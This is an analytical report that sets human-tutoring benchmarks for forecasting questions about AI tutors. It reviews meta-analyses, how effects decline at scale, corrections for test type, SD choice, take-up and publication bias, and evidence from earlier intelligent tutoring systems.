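The published replies to von Hippel mostly discuss what to do with the correction. Frederick Hess, an executive editor of Education Next, used the article in a Forbes column to question the post-pandemic tutoring boom. Several academics objected that the two-sigma claim was 40 years old and that everyone knew the newer research. Hess answered in *Academics and the People Who Don't Read Them* that most school leaders and technology investors don't know it. He pointed out that the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg organization had drawn on Bloom when they set a goal of at least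 2 SD in mathematics.

In Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*, Matthew Steinberg called the two-sigma claim "a vast overstatement" but warned that debunking it could distract from how well tutoring works. He cited an average effect of 0.29 SD across 89 randomized trials of tutoring, compared with 0.13 to 0.20 SD for smaller classes and less than 0.10 SD for summer school. Steinberg works for Accelerate, an organization that looks for effective tutoring programmes to expand, so he has a stake in tutoring's reputation.

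## Setting the human benchmark

Pooled estimates of the effect of human tutoring range from 0.16 to 0.84 SD, mostly because the reviews differ in who did the tutoring, which tests they accepted and how many students each programme served. A forecaster needs an estimate that matches the question on all three. For question C, about tutoring at scale, that estimate is much lower than the ones people usually quote.

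### Reviews of mostly small programmes

Cohen, Kulik and Kulik reviewed studies of peer tutoring in 1982. Researchers assigned students at random in some of these studies, but in others they only matched tutored students with similar ones, according to *Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review. Von Hippel reports that the average effect was 0.84 SD on narrow tests and 0.27 SD on standardized tests.

Kulik and Fletcher report an overall average of 0.40 SD, which fits those two figures if a little under a quarter of the results came from narrow tests. It also fits the separate averages in *Cross-Age Tutoring*, 0.29 SD for reading and 0.60 SD for mathematics, if a little over a third of the results came from mathematics.

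*The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) pooled 96 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.37 SD. The trials covered tutoring by teachers, volunteers, parents and paraprofessionals (trained or paid staff without a teaching certificate). Effects were larger for teachers and paraprofessionals than for volunteers and parents, and larger for tutoring during school hours than after school.

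In the journal version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (2024), the average fell to 0.29 SD. The most likely reason is a stricter rule about tests. The education site EdCentral reports that the 2024 version accepted only tests that the researchers and programme developers had not written themselves. The number of trials fell from 96 to about 90, and if all trials counted equally, the missing six would have needed an average effect of nearly 1.6 SD to explain the change. The new rule probably also removed results from narrow tests in studies that stayed in the review.

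The largest review supports that explanation. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, collected 265 randomized trials published between 1967 and 2023. Each trial had to involve a human tutor other than a parent, groups of eight or fewer, school-age students in an OECD country (mostly rich countries) and a test of reading or mathematics. Where possible, they used the effect of being offered tutoring. The average effect was 0.42 SD, and it fell by 0.07 SD when they left out tests designed by researchers, almost the same drop as between the two versions of Nickow's review.

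These figures come from the October 2024 working paper. The journal version, *What Impacts Should We Expect From Tutoring at Scale*, appeared in June 2026. An online summary by Kraft and colleagues gives the same number of trials and the same proportional decline at scale.

The 0.42 SD comes mostly from small programmes for young children. Of the trials, 59% offered tutoring to fewer than 100 students, and about half tested reading programmes in the first years of school. Questions A to D concern middle-school and high-school students, but only 33 trials included middle-school students and only nine included high-school students. The average effect was 0.38 SD for middle-school mathematics and 0.55 SD for high-school mathematics, but there were so few high-school results that the true average could be close to zero.

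Kraft and colleagues then kept only American programmes and standardized tests, and grouped the trials by the number of students offered tutoring:

| Students offered tutoring | Average effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.53 | −0.35 to 1.22 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.34 | −0.07 to 0.66 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.37 |
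| 1,000 or more | 0.16 | −0.15 to 0.46 | −0.47 to 0.78 |

We calculated the confidence intervals from the published standard errors. The prediction interval is wider because it also reflects differences between programmes. It shows where the true effect of one new programme would probably fall. In the bottom row, both intervals include zero. Only nine of the 265 trials were that large, so 0.16 SD is a rough guess at what a big programme achieves.

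### Why effects shrink as programmes grow

Publication bias may explain some of the decline. If researchers and journals leave disappointing small trials unpublished, the remaining small trials will overstate the benefits of tutoring. Kraft and colleagues found little sign of such missing trials, or of a pile-up of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. However, peer-reviewed studies had an average effect of 0.45 SD, compared with 0.22 SD for other studies. This gap doesn't prove bias, because the other studies are also newer, and newer studies tend to find smaller effects. Effects fell with size in both groups, so publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

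The choice of standard deviation (SD) may also inflate the effect sizes. Nearly nine in ten studies evaluated programmes for low-scoring students, whose scores vary less than those of all students, and dividing by a smaller SD gives a larger effect size. Small programmes may select students from a narrower range of scores, which would inflate their effects more, but Kraft and colleagues could not measure by how much.

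Large programmes also have different designs. About 49% of the smallest programmes were one-to-one, compared with 38% of those serving 1,000 students or more. The largest planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring, while those serving 100 to 399 students planned 39. The number of hours probably matters. An Italian online programme randomly assigned some students to six hours a week instead of three, and the longer version added 0.22 SD.

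Even so, when Kraft and colleagues adjusted for hours, group size, type of tutor, subject, test and other features, the link between programme size and effect weakened by only about 30%. Loeb and Robinson attribute a substantial share of the decline to fewer hours and larger groups. Their claim is a little stronger than this result supports, but the adjustment used planned hours, and students in large programmes may have received far fewer.

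Smaller programmes also had more students with additional needs. In programmes with fewer than 100 students, 31% were still learning English and 29% received special education, compared with 17% and 18% in larger programmes. Some earlier trials found that students who were further behind gained more from tutoring. If that is generally true, a programme will, as it grows, reach more students who gain less.

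Few trials measured how well tutors and schools delivered a programme, so the evidence on quality is indirect. Kraft and colleagues looked at programmes that combined the usual recommendations: tutoring in person, at school and in school hours, at least three times a week, for 15 hours or more, with no more than three students per tutor and a set curriculum. Among American programmes with all these features, the average effect on standardized test scores was 0.42 SD with fewer than 100 students and 0.25 SD with 400 to 999. This decline is somewhat less steep than the one in the table above. When the researchers also excluded extreme results and studies from before 2010, the decline up to 999 students disappeared, but the figure for the largest of these programmes came from only 16 estimates. Only one programme with 1,000 students or more had all the features, so it's unknown whether good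 design prevents the decline at the size question C requires.

### What large programmes have achieved

Saga Education's programme in Chicago is the best evidence that tutoring can help thousands of older students with mathematics. Its trials ran from 2013 to 2017 and included 5,300 students in grades 9 and 10, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men. Loeb and Robinson report that taking part raised mathematics scores by 0.18 to 0.40 SD. The average effect across all students offered tutoring was smaller, because some of them did not take part. The gains also took a lot of tutoring, with participants receiving 34 to 82 hours a year.

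The University of Chicago's Personalized Learning Initiative has tried to spread this kind of tutoring to ordinary school systems, with much smaller effects. In 2023–24 Bhatt and colleagues randomly assigned 17,330 students in eight school systems. Taking part raised scores by 0.055 SD in the more expensive programmes and by 0.085 SD in the cheaper ones, which mostly had larger groups. That difference could easily be due to chance. The cheaper version in Greenville, South Carolina, was software with no tutor, so 0.085 SD is not purely an effect of human tutoring.

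Bhatt and colleagues think the main problem was too little tutoring. Average tutoring time in the eight school systems ranged from 631 to 2,287 minutes over the year. Education Week (2025) describes the research-backed standard as about 50 hours, or 3,000 minutes, in a single semester. Schools told the researchers that they had too many other demands on the school day, and several systems did not start until spring. The gap with Saga is slightly exaggerated, because the averages for the eight systems include students who never attended, while Saga's range covers only participants.

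In their analysis, each minute of tutoring produced about as much learning as a minute with Saga. If so, tripling the minutes would roughly triple the effect. But this conclusion depends on a handful of school systems, and the researchers drew their trend lines through zero, which assumes that learning is proportional to time. Nobody randomly assigned the minutes either, so systems that delivered more tutoring may also have delivered better tutoring.

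New Mexico's part of the Initiative may have done better than average. UChicago Education Lab's *The Impact of Virtual High Dosage Tutoring in New Mexico* (2025) covers 1,462 students in 18 middle schools, where tutors worked online with one to four students at a time. The Overdeck Family Foundation, which helps fund the Initiative, reports a preliminary finding that tutored students learned about 38% more mathematics over the year. A normal yearly gain is 0.4 SD or less, so the extra learning is at most about 0.15 SD.

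Huffaker, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the One-Teacher Model*, also found that schools delivered much less tutoring than planned. They tested two programmes in which classroom paraprofessionals tutored children in their first years of school. In the mathematics trial, with 1,069 children in 37 schools, students offered tutoring attended an average of 18 of the 50 planned sessions. In the much smaller reading trial, they attended an average of 42 sessions against a target of 140. The effect of being offered tutoring was below 0.05 SD in both trials and not statistically significant.

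In the few schools that delivered at least 80% of the mathematics sessions, the effect was 0.28 SD. The comparison within those schools was still randomised, but schools that stick to a timetable may be unusual in other ways, so other schools might not gain as much by adding sessions. More sessions did not help in reading. Every child had to start the reading programme at lesson one, even those who already knew the material, and Huffaker and colleagues suspect that this limited what the stronger readers could gain.

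Studies without random assignment cover even larger programmes. Kraft and colleagues summarize several of them:

- Nashville's public schools hired their own teachers as tutors and reached more than 4,000 students by spring 2023, with good attendance. Reading scores rose by 0.09 SD, but mathematics scores did not rise.
- Carolyn Heinrich and other researchers studied after-school tutoring that private companies provided with federal money under the No Child Left Behind Act. Effects were often 0.10 SD or less. Attendance was poor, groups were large and students kept getting new tutors.
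- Eight American school districts provided tutoring and small-group teaching to more than 12,000 students in 2022–23. The average effect in mathematics was 0.03 SD, which was not statistically significant.
- The UK's National Tutoring Programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 SD in its third year among pupils aged about 7 to 11, and had no effect among those aged 14 to 16.

These estimates could be too low, because schools often choose students for tutoring when a teacher notices them slipping, and earlier test scores may not capture that. But this bias is unlikely to have hidden large gains in so many places. Together with the Initiative's randomized results, the studies suggest that effects in ordinary large programmes are often below 0.10 SD, and that Saga's are exceptional.

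### What one-to-one tutoring adds over pairs

Much of the evidence on tutoring comes from small groups. Only 46% of the programmes in Kraft and colleagues' review were one-to-one. Saga's tutors taught pairs, and most tutors in the Personalized Learning Initiative had at least four students. Questions A and B compare an AI tutor with a human who has only one student, so a benchmark drawn from group programmes may be too low. K-12 Dive's *Virtual tutoring studies offer hope for early literacy outcomes* does report significant reading gains from a large one-to-one programme in Kansas City, in a study of 1,550 students.

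After adjusting for differences such as programme size, Kraft and colleagues found that tutoring in pairs had an effect 0.05 SD larger than one-to-one tutoring, well within the margin of error. The unadjusted average effects on American standardized tests were 0.47 SD for one-to-one tutoring and 0.30 SD for pairs, but one-to-one programmes are more often small, and small programmes have larger effects regardless of group size.

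Trials that randomly assign students to one format or the other give a cleaner answer. Kraft and colleagues list three that compared one-to-one tutoring with pairs:

| Trial | Students tutored | Advantage of one-to-one (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Online tutoring in several subjects, Italy | 607 | 0.09 |
| Online reading tutoring for young children | 1,080 | 0.03 and 0.06, on two measures |
| Kindergarten reading | 54 | −0.37 to −0.06, on seven measures |

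Weighting each trial's average by its number of students gives one-to-one tutoring an advantage of about 0.05 SD. None of the three trials tested tutoring in mathematics alone. One small mathematics trial, with 180 tutored students, found that one-to-one tutoring beat groups of three by 0.14 SD, so the benefit may be greater when the alternative is a larger tutoring group.

An advantage of only 0.05 SD is surprising, because Loeb and Robinson cite evidence that students tutored alone get more than twice as much individual attention as students tutored in pairs. Perhaps students in pairs also learn while the tutor is helping their partner. For questions A and B, adding 0.05 SD to a benchmark from paired tutoring is reasonable. Question C needs no adjustment, because it concerns programmes as schools run them.

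### Benchmarks for the four questions

**Question A** concerns a single hour, and none of the reviews gives an average effect for one session. The nearest figure is the 1982 review's 0.84 SD on narrow tests, which comes from whole programmes with children as tutors. The effect of one hour could be much smaller because there is less time to learn, or similar because the test covers only that hour's material. A forecaster should therefore rely on the human-tutor and no-tutor groups that question A requires in each trial.

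**Question B** includes its own human comparison, but a rough benchmark helps in judging how hard it is to pass. The 0.38 SD average for middle-school mathematics is a sensible starting point. It should not be raised for one-to-one tutoring, because many of the programmes behind it were small and some of the tests were narrow. Some of the gain will probably fade in the three months before the test. Loeb and Robinson cite one study in which gains from small-group mathematics teaching lasted after the tutoring ended, but the reviews give no average for delayed tests. If half the gain remained, the human benchmark would be about 0.2 SD, and an AI tutor would have to add at least 0.15 SD to deliver three quarters of it. The measured shortfall could then be no more than 0.05 SD, so the three-quarters rule would be stricter than the 0.15 SD margin.

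**Question C** has the most directly relevant evidence, though the panel will have to decide how to combine it. Kraft and colleagues' 0.16 SD is the effect of being offered tutoring in large American programmes, measured on standardized tests. On its own, it does not meet the requirement that the human gain be clearly above zero. The Personalized Learning Initiative gives a more precise figure, averaging 0.07 SD across its two kinds of programme, but this is the effect on students who used the tutoring. If 80% of the students offered tutoring took part, the effect of the offer would be about 0.06 SD. The midpoint between 0.06 and 0.16 is 0.11, and the weak mathematics results in Nashville, the UK and the eight American districts are a reason to go slightly lower. A benchmark of 0.10 SD seems about right, with a plausible range of 0.05 to 0.16.

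The choice of benchmark substantially changes what an AI tutor needs to pass. With a benchmark of 0.10 SD, its estimated effect must be at least 0.075 SD, with a 90% interval wholly above zero. With a benchmark of 0.16 SD, the estimate must be at least 0.12 SD, with a 90% interval wholly above 0.06 SD.

**Question D** sets its own bar at 2 SD. Kraft and colleagues did find some effects that large, with the top 2.5% of their 2,223 estimates all above 2.2 SD. But they also reported where the most extreme 2.5% at each end came from. All 110 of those estimates came from programmes with fewer than 400 students, and 97 from programmes with fewer than 100. Question D requires a trial of at least 500 students, so a human programme would almost certainly fail it too.

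| Question | Human benchmark | Where it comes from | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one hour, tested the same day | Measured within each trial | No pooled figure for one session; 0.84 SD for whole programmes on narrow tests | Poor |
| B: a term, tested at least three months later | About 0.2 SD | Half of the 0.38 SD average for middle-school mathematics | Rough, because the fading is assumed |
| C: a school year, at scale | About 0.10 SD (0.05 to 0.16) | Large randomized trials, adjusted for newer results | Good on size and tests, but with few trials |
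| D: the two-sigma claim | 2 SD, fixed by the question | Human programmes with 100 to 999 students average 0.21 to 0.30 SD | Not a realistic human benchmark |

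## Making different studies comparable

The benchmark of 0.10 SD for question C is the effect of offering human tutoring in large programmes, measured on broad tests. Published results for AI tutors often measure something else, such as how much 100 willing users gained on a test the developers wrote. The checklist below lists seven features to check before comparing an AI tutor's result with the benchmark.

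| Check | Case to watch for | How the effect looks | Rough correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Narrow, or written by the researchers | Too large | Divide by 2 (plausible range 1.7 to 4) |
| Standard deviation | From a sample of similar students | Too large | Multiply by sample SD ÷ population SD |
| | From gains or school averages | Usually too large | Divide by 1.5 to 3, or calculate it from the raw scores |
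| Comparison | No teaching at all | Too large | No reliable factor |
| | Other good software | Too small | No reliable factor |
| Offer or use | Effect on users only | Too large | Multiply by the share who took part |
| Timing | Test straight after the last session | Larger than it will be months later | No reliable factor |
| Size | A few hundred students or fewer | Usually too large | About half on average, but unreliable for any one trial |
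| Publication | Weaker results may be missing | Too large | No reliable factor |

### Who wrote the test and what it covers

Researchers who write their own tests can unintentionally favour what their programme taught. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, analysed 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes and found that effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests.

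Part of that gap could arise because different kinds of programme use different kinds of test. Comparing two tests within one study avoids this problem. Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) did this, drawing on 373 studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, according to EdCentral. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) cites their finding that, within the same study, effects were 0.24 to 0.32 SD larger on the researchers' own tests than on independent ones.

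For tutoring, Kraft and colleagues found that effects were 0.22 SD larger on researcher-made tests than on other tests, after adjusting for programme size and other features. Leaving researcher-made tests out lowered their average effect by only 0.07 SD, which is consistent with the larger gap if those tests carried a little under a third of the weight in the average.

Gilbert and Soland found a smaller gap in their own data, where 54 effects from 32 trials averaged 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.24 SD on researcher-made ones. Because they had students' answers to individual questions, they could check possible explanations. The number of questions, the reliability of the test and the range of difficulty explained almost none of the gap. It shrank slightly, to 0.12 SD, when they accounted for programmes affecting some questions more than others. In one vocabulary test, for example, the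 effect was over 3 SD on the word "settle", which the programme reportedly hadn't taught, compared with about 0.5 SD overall.

Most of the gap remains unexplained, so nobody can work out the correction for a particular test by inspecting it. Dividing the effect by two is a reasonable default. Subtracting 0.14 SD would fit Gilbert and Soland's average equally well, but it would only reduce an effect of 0.60 SD to 0.46, and very large effects most need checking.

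A test can also be independent and still narrow. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a school trial in Sierra Leone in which an outside contractor wrote the mathematics test but matched it to the curriculum. That trial's result should probably be reduced, but by less than half. Test format also matters. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies* (Evans and Yuan, 2022) reports that effects in poorer countries were twice as large on multiple-choice tests as on tests with open-ended questions.

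### Which standard deviation the researchers used

Researchers have some choice in which SD they divide a gain by. If a tutoring programme takes only weak students, their scores may have an SD of 8 points when the SD for all students is 10. A gain of 2.4 points is then 0.30 SD using the weak students' SD and 0.24 SD using the SD for all students. Readers can convert exactly between the two when a study gives the raw gain and both SDs, but many studies don't. Rossiter and colleagues found that only 23% of 171 papers on reading and language programmes in poorer countries gave both raw and standardized effects.

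Effect sizes can be larger when researchers divide by the SD of gains, meaning each student's second score minus the first. Kraft advises readers to expect effects about 1.5 to 3 times as large when researchers use the SD of gains or school averages instead of the SD of individual students' scores.

*StudentBench*, for example, compared AI tutors, human tutors and no tutoring over a one-hour session. Northcutt and colleagues set their equivalence margin at 0.25 SD of gains, or 4.09 percentage points, so one SD of gains is 4.09 ÷ 0.25, or about 16.4 points. Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 points more than students with no tutor, an effect of 6.15 ÷ 16.4, or about 0.38 SD of gains. On a 27-question test, 6.15 points is between one and two more right answers.

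This is not the same as 0.38 SD of scores. Strong students tend to score well on both tests and weak students badly on both. Subtracting the first score from the second removes much of that lasting difference, and what remains is how much each student improved, plus luck. If scores are equally spread on the two tests, then

SD of gains = SD of scores × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the correlation between the two tests. It is 0 if the first score is no guide to the second, and 1 if it predicts the second perfectly. The table applies the formula to *StudentBench* for three assumed correlations.

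| Correlation between the tests | One SD of scores (points) | AI tutor's effect (SD of scores) | Margin of 0.25 SD of scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 0.38 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 21.1 | 0.29 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 25.9 | 0.24 | 6.5 |

The two measures are equal only when the correlation between the two tests is 0.5. Below that, the effect in SDs of scores is larger. For two tests of the same skills on the same day, 0.7 is a reasonable guess, which makes the effect roughly 0.3 SD. Northcutt and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can calculate the actual correlation.

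Measurement error is another reason the SD of gains is a poor unit for comparing studies. In a study that Kraft cites, error accounted for 17% of the variance in test scores but 84% of the variance in gains. The SD of gains may therefore depend mostly on how noisy the test is.

Question A has to specify which SD its margin uses. In the bottom row of the table, a margin of 0.25 SD of scores is 6.5 points, which is more than the AI tutor's advantage over no tutoring. The rule that an AI tutor must deliver three quarters of the human gain doesn't depend on the choice of SD, because the SD cancels out when one gain is divided by the other.

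### The comparison group and the share who took part

In Anania's and Burke's studies, tutored students scored 2 standard deviations (SD) above students in ordinary lessons but only 0.9 SD above students in mastery learning. The tutoring was identical, so the difference came from the comparison group. Kraft gives a similar example from preschools. Early trials of the Perry Preschool Project compared it mostly with care at home, while many children in the comparison group for the later Head Start study attended another preschool. This is one reason Head Start's measured effects were smaller.

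The easiest comparison for an AI tutor to beat is no teaching at all. The students without a tutor in *StudentBench* watched videos unrelated to the test, so the AI tutor's advantage includes whatever an hour with a textbook would have added. Ordinary lessons are harder to beat, and good practice software is harder still. Comparison students may also use ChatGPT for their homework, which would reduce the measured effect even if the tutor worked well. There is no general factor for converting results from one comparison to another, so the best substitute is a separate trial of the alternative. If software adds 0.10 SD to ordinary lessons and an AI tutor adds 0.05 SD to the software, the AI tutor adds about 0.15 SD to ordinary lessons, provided the students and tests were similar.

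Converting between the effect of offering a tutor and the effect of using it is usually simpler. The Sierra Leone trial found that the offer had an effect of 0.258 SD, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that Google had requested. Dividing 0.258 by 0.69 gives 0.37 SD, close to the 0.380 SD that Google reports for reaching 12 hours.

Even here, "users" can mean different things. Google also estimates that each hour added 0.016 SD, or only 0.19 SD for 12 hours. The higher figure counts the whole gain as the effect of reaching 12 hours, including anything students learned in later hours and anything gained by students who stopped sooner. A forecaster working on question C can use the 0.258 instead of choosing between these two estimates.

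Using a reported effect of the offer is also safer than calculating one. Kraft describes a tutoring trial with 41% take-up and effects of 0.23 SD for users and 0.13 SD for the offer. Multiplying 0.23 by 0.41 gives only 0.09, so the researchers must have done more than divide the offer's effect by the take-up rate to get the effect for users.

### How gains fade

Effects usually shrink after a programme ends. Tutored students forget some of what they learned, and untutored students may catch up when their class reaches the same topic. Kraft cites lottery studies of Boston charter high schools, which found large effects on test scores at the time, more moderate effects on going to college and limited effects on finishing it. But these studies compare different outcomes, so they don't show how quickly a gain in algebra disappears.

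Kraft doesn't give a rate at which gains fade, and a single rate is unlikely to fit both a one-hour session and a year of tutoring. The earlier benchmark for question B assumed that half the gain would remain after three months. The starting figure of 0.38 SD would fall to 0.11 if 30% remained and to 0.27 if 70% remained.

Fading also makes B's 0.15 SD margin easier to meet, but not the three-quarters rule. If gains of 0.40 SD from human tutoring and 0.20 SD from an AI tutor both fade by half, the gap narrows from 0.20 to 0.10 SD, which is within the margin, but the AI tutor's gain is still only half the human tutor's.

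Students' gains from an AI tutor might also fade faster or more slowly than gains from a human tutor. Finding out requires a delayed test of both groups.

### Small trials and missing results

Effects tend to be smaller in larger trials. In Kraft's collection of 747 trials, the median effect was 0.10 SD overall, but 0.24 SD in studies with up to 100 students and 0.03 SD in those with more than 2,000. Evans and Yuan found a similar pattern in poorer countries, with medians of 0.23 SD in trials with up to 732 students and 0.06 SD in trials with more than 4,974. Cheung and Slavin estimated a smaller difference, with effects in small studies about twice those in large ones.

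Chance is one reason small trials report larger effects than big ones when researchers publish mainly significant results. In a trial with 100 students, half of them tutored, the measured effect must be at least about 0.39 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, every significant positive result from such a trial will be nearly four times that size or more. With 2,000 students, the threshold is about 0.09 SD, so a significant result can be close to the true effect.

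Kraft reports that a US government fund chose 67 programmes to expand because of their earlier success, and only 12 had significant positive effects at larger scale. Some of the earlier results were probably due to luck, but large programmes are also harder to run well.

Evidence is mixed on whether published studies report larger effects. Cheung and Slavin found effects about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished documents. Among tutoring programmes with at least 1,000 students, Kraft and colleagues found an average of 0.33 SD in peer-reviewed studies and 0.09 SD in others, though they had very few trials of that size. In Evans and Yuan's trials, the median effect was slightly smaller in journals (0.09 SD) than elsewhere (0.11 SD). Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of the effects researchers had released from randomized trials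 were below 0.05 SD, and argues that many more failures remain hidden.

Trials whose researchers had to register their plans and report the results give a better idea of the full range of effects. Kraft's 2020 collection includes 49 such trials funded by the US Department of Education, with a median effect of 0.03 SD. For AI tutors, a forecaster can search trial registers for studies that should have finished and ask what happened to them. One missing result may just be delayed, but several from the same company would be a reason to trust its published results less.

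An effect of 0.10 SD is larger than about three quarters of the effects in Kraft's trials with more than 2,000 students. Kraft calls effects of 0.20 SD or more large in general, but considers 0.10 or 0.15 SD impressive in a large, preregistered trial with a broad test. An AI tutor that met question C's benchmark and the human tutors it matched would therefore both be doing unusually well for an education programme.

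### Applying several corrections at once

Suppose a company publishes a trial of its AI tutor with 150 students. Users gained 0.60 SD on the company's own test, and 75% of the students offered the tutor used it. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.75 gives an average effect of 0.45 SD across all students offered the tutor. Halving that because the company used its own test gives about 0.23 SD. Halving again for the small sample and once more for publication bias would leave about 0.06 SD.

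The last two steps probably correct too much, because the features they adjust for overlap. Trying out a new test costs less in a small trial, and small trials are also the most likely to go unpublished when the results disappoint. Gilbert and Soland found larger effects in smaller samples, but the link was no longer clear once they allowed for effects that varied across test questions. The correction for researcher-made tests is easier to defend as a separate step, since Kraft and colleagues still found a gap between these and other tests after adjusting for programme size.

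A forecaster could reasonably estimate that the company's result corresponds to an effect of between 0.06 and 0.23 SD in a large programme. That range includes both failure and success on question C. One trial with 2,000 students and a broad test would be more useful than any further adjustment.

### Converting effects into years of learning

Companies and journalists often translate effect sizes into years or months of learning:

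years of learning = effect size ÷ SD gained in a normal school year

Google states that the 0.258 SD effect in its Sierra Leone trial, which lasted about two months, equals roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. Dividing 0.258 by a World Bank estimate that students in poorer countries gain 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy per school year gives the same range. At 0.4 SD a year, a rough and rather generous figure for American secondary students, the effect equals about 0.65 of a year.

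The American figures come from averages that Howard Bloom (not Benjamin Bloom, who made the two-sigma claim) and other researchers published in 2008. The figures vary greatly by age, as the table shows.

| Normal year used for comparison | SD per year | 0.258 SD becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy in poorer countries, low estimate | 0.15 | 1.7 years |
| Literacy in poorer countries, high estimate | 0.21 | 1.2 years |
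| American secondary students, rough figure | 0.40 | 0.65 years |
| American mathematics, grade 7 | 0.30 | 0.86 years |
| American mathematics, grade 12 | 0.01 | 26 years |

The last row is absurd because older students' scores on these tests barely rise during the year, so almost any effect looks enormous. The same calculation makes programmes look more effective in places where ordinary schools teach little, so a child in Sierra Leone who gains "1.5 years" may have learned less than an American child who gains one year.

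Google's conversion has further problems. The trial tested mathematics, while the World Bank estimate is for literacy. Google cites Evans and Yuan's article for its benchmark, but that article is mainly a collection of programme effects and refers to their 2019 work for how much students learn in a year. The range of 1.2 to 1.7 years also leaves out the trial's margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, which at the same yearly rates is about seven weeks to more than three years of learning.

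A year of learning can mean everything students gain in a year or only the part due to school. Kraft notes that schools account for only about 40% of the gains American students make in a year, with the rest coming from growing up and from life outside school. If students normally gain 0.4 SD in a year, school adds about 0.16 SD, and Google's result becomes 1.6 years of schooling instead of 0.65 years of learning. Rossiter and colleagues warn that converting effect sizes into years can compound any distortion already in them.

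A forecaster should convert a claim in years of learning back to standard deviations (SD) by multiplying the number of years by the yearly figure the source used. "Two years of learning" is 0.30 to 0.42 SD at the World Bank's rates but 0.80 SD at the rough American rate. If the source gives neither its yearly figure nor the original effect size, forecasters can't compare the claim with the human benchmarks.

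## Using earlier tutoring software as a base rate

A base rate is a record of how similar things turned out before. The closest precedent for AI tutors is the intelligent tutoring system, which researchers have been testing since the 1980s. These systems were nearly as effective as human tutors in short experiments, but in schools they have typically raised scores on broad tests by about 0.1 standard deviations.

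### How an intelligent tutoring system works

*Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) lists four usual parts of a tutoring system: a screen to work on, a model of the subject, an estimate of what the student knows, and rules for teaching, such as when to give a hint.

Suppose a student is solving 4x − 7 = 9. The model of the subject contains the correct steps (add 7 to both sides, then divide by 4) and, in some systems, common mistakes. She types 4x = 2. The software matches this to a stored mistake (subtracting 7 from the right-hand side instead of adding it) and displays the hint for it, perhaps "What would cancel the −7?" She changes her line to 4x = 16 and gets x = 4. Simpler software checks only the final answer, so it would have marked x = 0.5 wrong without locating the error. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* calls help with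 each step the inner loop and the choice of the next problem the outer loop.

That choice depends on the estimate of what she knows. Cognitive Tutor, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, keeps a probability for each skill and updates it after each step. Say there is a 40% chance that she can already cancel a term. Students with the skill get such a step right 90% of the time, and students without it guess right 20% of the time. After one correct step, the probability that she has the skill is

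0.4 × 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

A second correct step raises it to 93% and a third to 98%. If the rule for moving on is 95%, she starts a new skill after three correct steps. A mistake on the first step would instead have cut the probability to about 8%. (The real calculation also allows for students learning as they practise.)

### How close the software came to human tutors

Before 2011, people commonly believed that software that checks only answers added 0.3 SD, intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) 1 SD and human tutors 2 SD. They reasoned that more frequent interaction produces more learning. VanLehn's 2011 review did not support this. The averages below come from his talk that year, *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*. "No tutoring" means teaching the same content without a tutor, for example from a textbook.

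| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Average advantage of the first (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-checking software and no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step software and no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 |
| Dialogue software and no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutors and no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 |
| Human tutors and step-by-step software | 10 | 0.21 |
| Dialogue software and step-by-step software | 11 | 0.16 |

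The usual averages, 0.76 SD for step-by-step software and 0.79 SD for human tutors, are almost identical, but they come from different sets of experiments, with different students and tests. In the ten comparisons that tested the two directly against each other, human tutors were 0.21 SD ahead on average, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. If human tutors add 0.79 SD and the software adds 0.21 SD less, the software delivers about 73% of the human gain, just short of the three quarters that question A requires.

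The human average is also sensitive to a single study, Anania's one-to-one experiment. Kulik and Fletcher report that the average falls to 0.68 SD without her result.

Other reviews also found human tutors slightly ahead in direct comparisons. Ma and colleagues pooled 107 effects from 14,321 participants and found software 0.42 SD ahead of ordinary classes and 0.11 SD behind one-to-one human tutoring, though the 0.11 SD gap was not statistically significant. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's 2014 review of college studies, which Kulik and Fletcher summarize, found software 0.25 SD behind human tutors. These results support describing software as close to human tutors, but not as equal to them.

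Nearly all of VanLehn's comparisons probably used narrow tests. His summary figures don't separate narrow tests from broad ones, but in the experiments he described in most detail, students studied physics for a few hours and were then tested on that material.

### Why human tutors weren't further ahead

VanLehn's point about the stricter pass mark may explain Anania's unusually large result, but not why other human tutors did only slightly better than software. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews studies of actual tutoring sessions and concludes that most tutors rarely do the clever things people imagine.

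Human tutors usually notice which skills a student lacks, but they seldom work out the false belief behind a mistake. When researchers told tutors about their students' misconceptions, the tutors typically taught no better. Tutors tend to take problems in a fixed order from easy to hard and to move on after two or three right answers, much as the software does. Students also make little use of the freedom to ask questions. Medical students tutored over chat asked roughly three substantial questions an hour. The skilled tutor that Asher and colleagues describe, who diagnoses each gap in understanding, may therefore be unusually good.

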